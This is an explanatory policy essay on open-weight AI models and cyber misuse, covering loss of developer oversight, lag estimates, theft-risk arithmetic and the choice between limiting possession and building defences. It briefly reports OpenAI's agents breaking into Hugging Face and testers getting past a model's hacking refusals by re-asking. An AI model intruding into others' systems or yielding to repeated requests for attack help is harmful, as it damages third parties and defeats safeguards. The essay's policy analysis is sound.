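Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no custodian is left to register or inspect. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Anyone can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. Safeguards hardly got in the way of AISI's tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers asked again.

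Running a model takes computing power as well as a copy of its weights. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind Firefox, describes a set-up for Kimi K3 that uses 64 or more AI chips. If each chip were equal to an H100, that would be at least four times the draft treaty's threshold of 16, so a register of chips would cover many of those able to run the model on their own machines. It would miss users of smaller models, some of which fit on a single chip.

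Open-weight models also limit how long a closed model is worth guarding, because a thief has little reason to steal it once an open model is equally capable. Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ by subject and by method.

| Source and date | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
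| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier, and the lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

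The larger gap in hacking matters more for misuse. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2, the leading open model of mid-2026, to be significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

These gaps shorten the period in which a theft does harm. With a hundred custodians, each with a 1% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is about 22% within three months of a model's release and 42% within six and a half months. With five custodians, the chances are 1% and 3%. Limiting the number of custodians therefore greatly reduces the risk, even if the weights are worth keeping secret for only half a year.

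All four estimates compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a thief who took an unreleased one could gain a longer lead. Rivals can also close the gap without stealing weights. According to a later RAND study, the techniques behind a model are much harder to protect than a file because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories.

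### Whether to limit possession or build defences

Some people conclude that governments should worry less about who has the weights and more about preventing harm from their use. A costly effort to guard a closed model achieves little if an equally capable one will be free to download within months. Better-defended computers help against attackers whether they stole a model or downloaded it legally.

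Supporters of open models add that defenders need them too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) bases its case on ownership. It describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose crop disease on a phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but these are real uses that a rule confining weights to a few custodians would obstruct.

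Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, says attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time". Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can look for and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model without safeguards.

Anthropic used the delay this way when its tests found that a new model, Mythos 5, was much better at hacking. It held back general release, gave invited organisations access and began a joint project to secure critical software. It later released the same weights to the public under another name, with broader safeguards.

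Each new closed model also renews the delay, so defenders who keep up have several months' warning of what attackers will be able to do. That warning may be getting shorter, as AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025. It also helps only organisations that act on it. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, the published fix revealed the flaw's location to the attacker, so a software maker that delivers fixes slowly loses some of the advantage.

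The two policies compete for money mainly when there are many custodians. Keeping a model with five companies that already have guards and security teams costs relatively little, and even a three-month delay is probably worth the cost. Bringing a hundred small sites up to SL3 would cost far more and still leave a considerable risk of theft. Where customers accept network access, most of that money would probably do more good if spent on fixing the software that attackers exploit.
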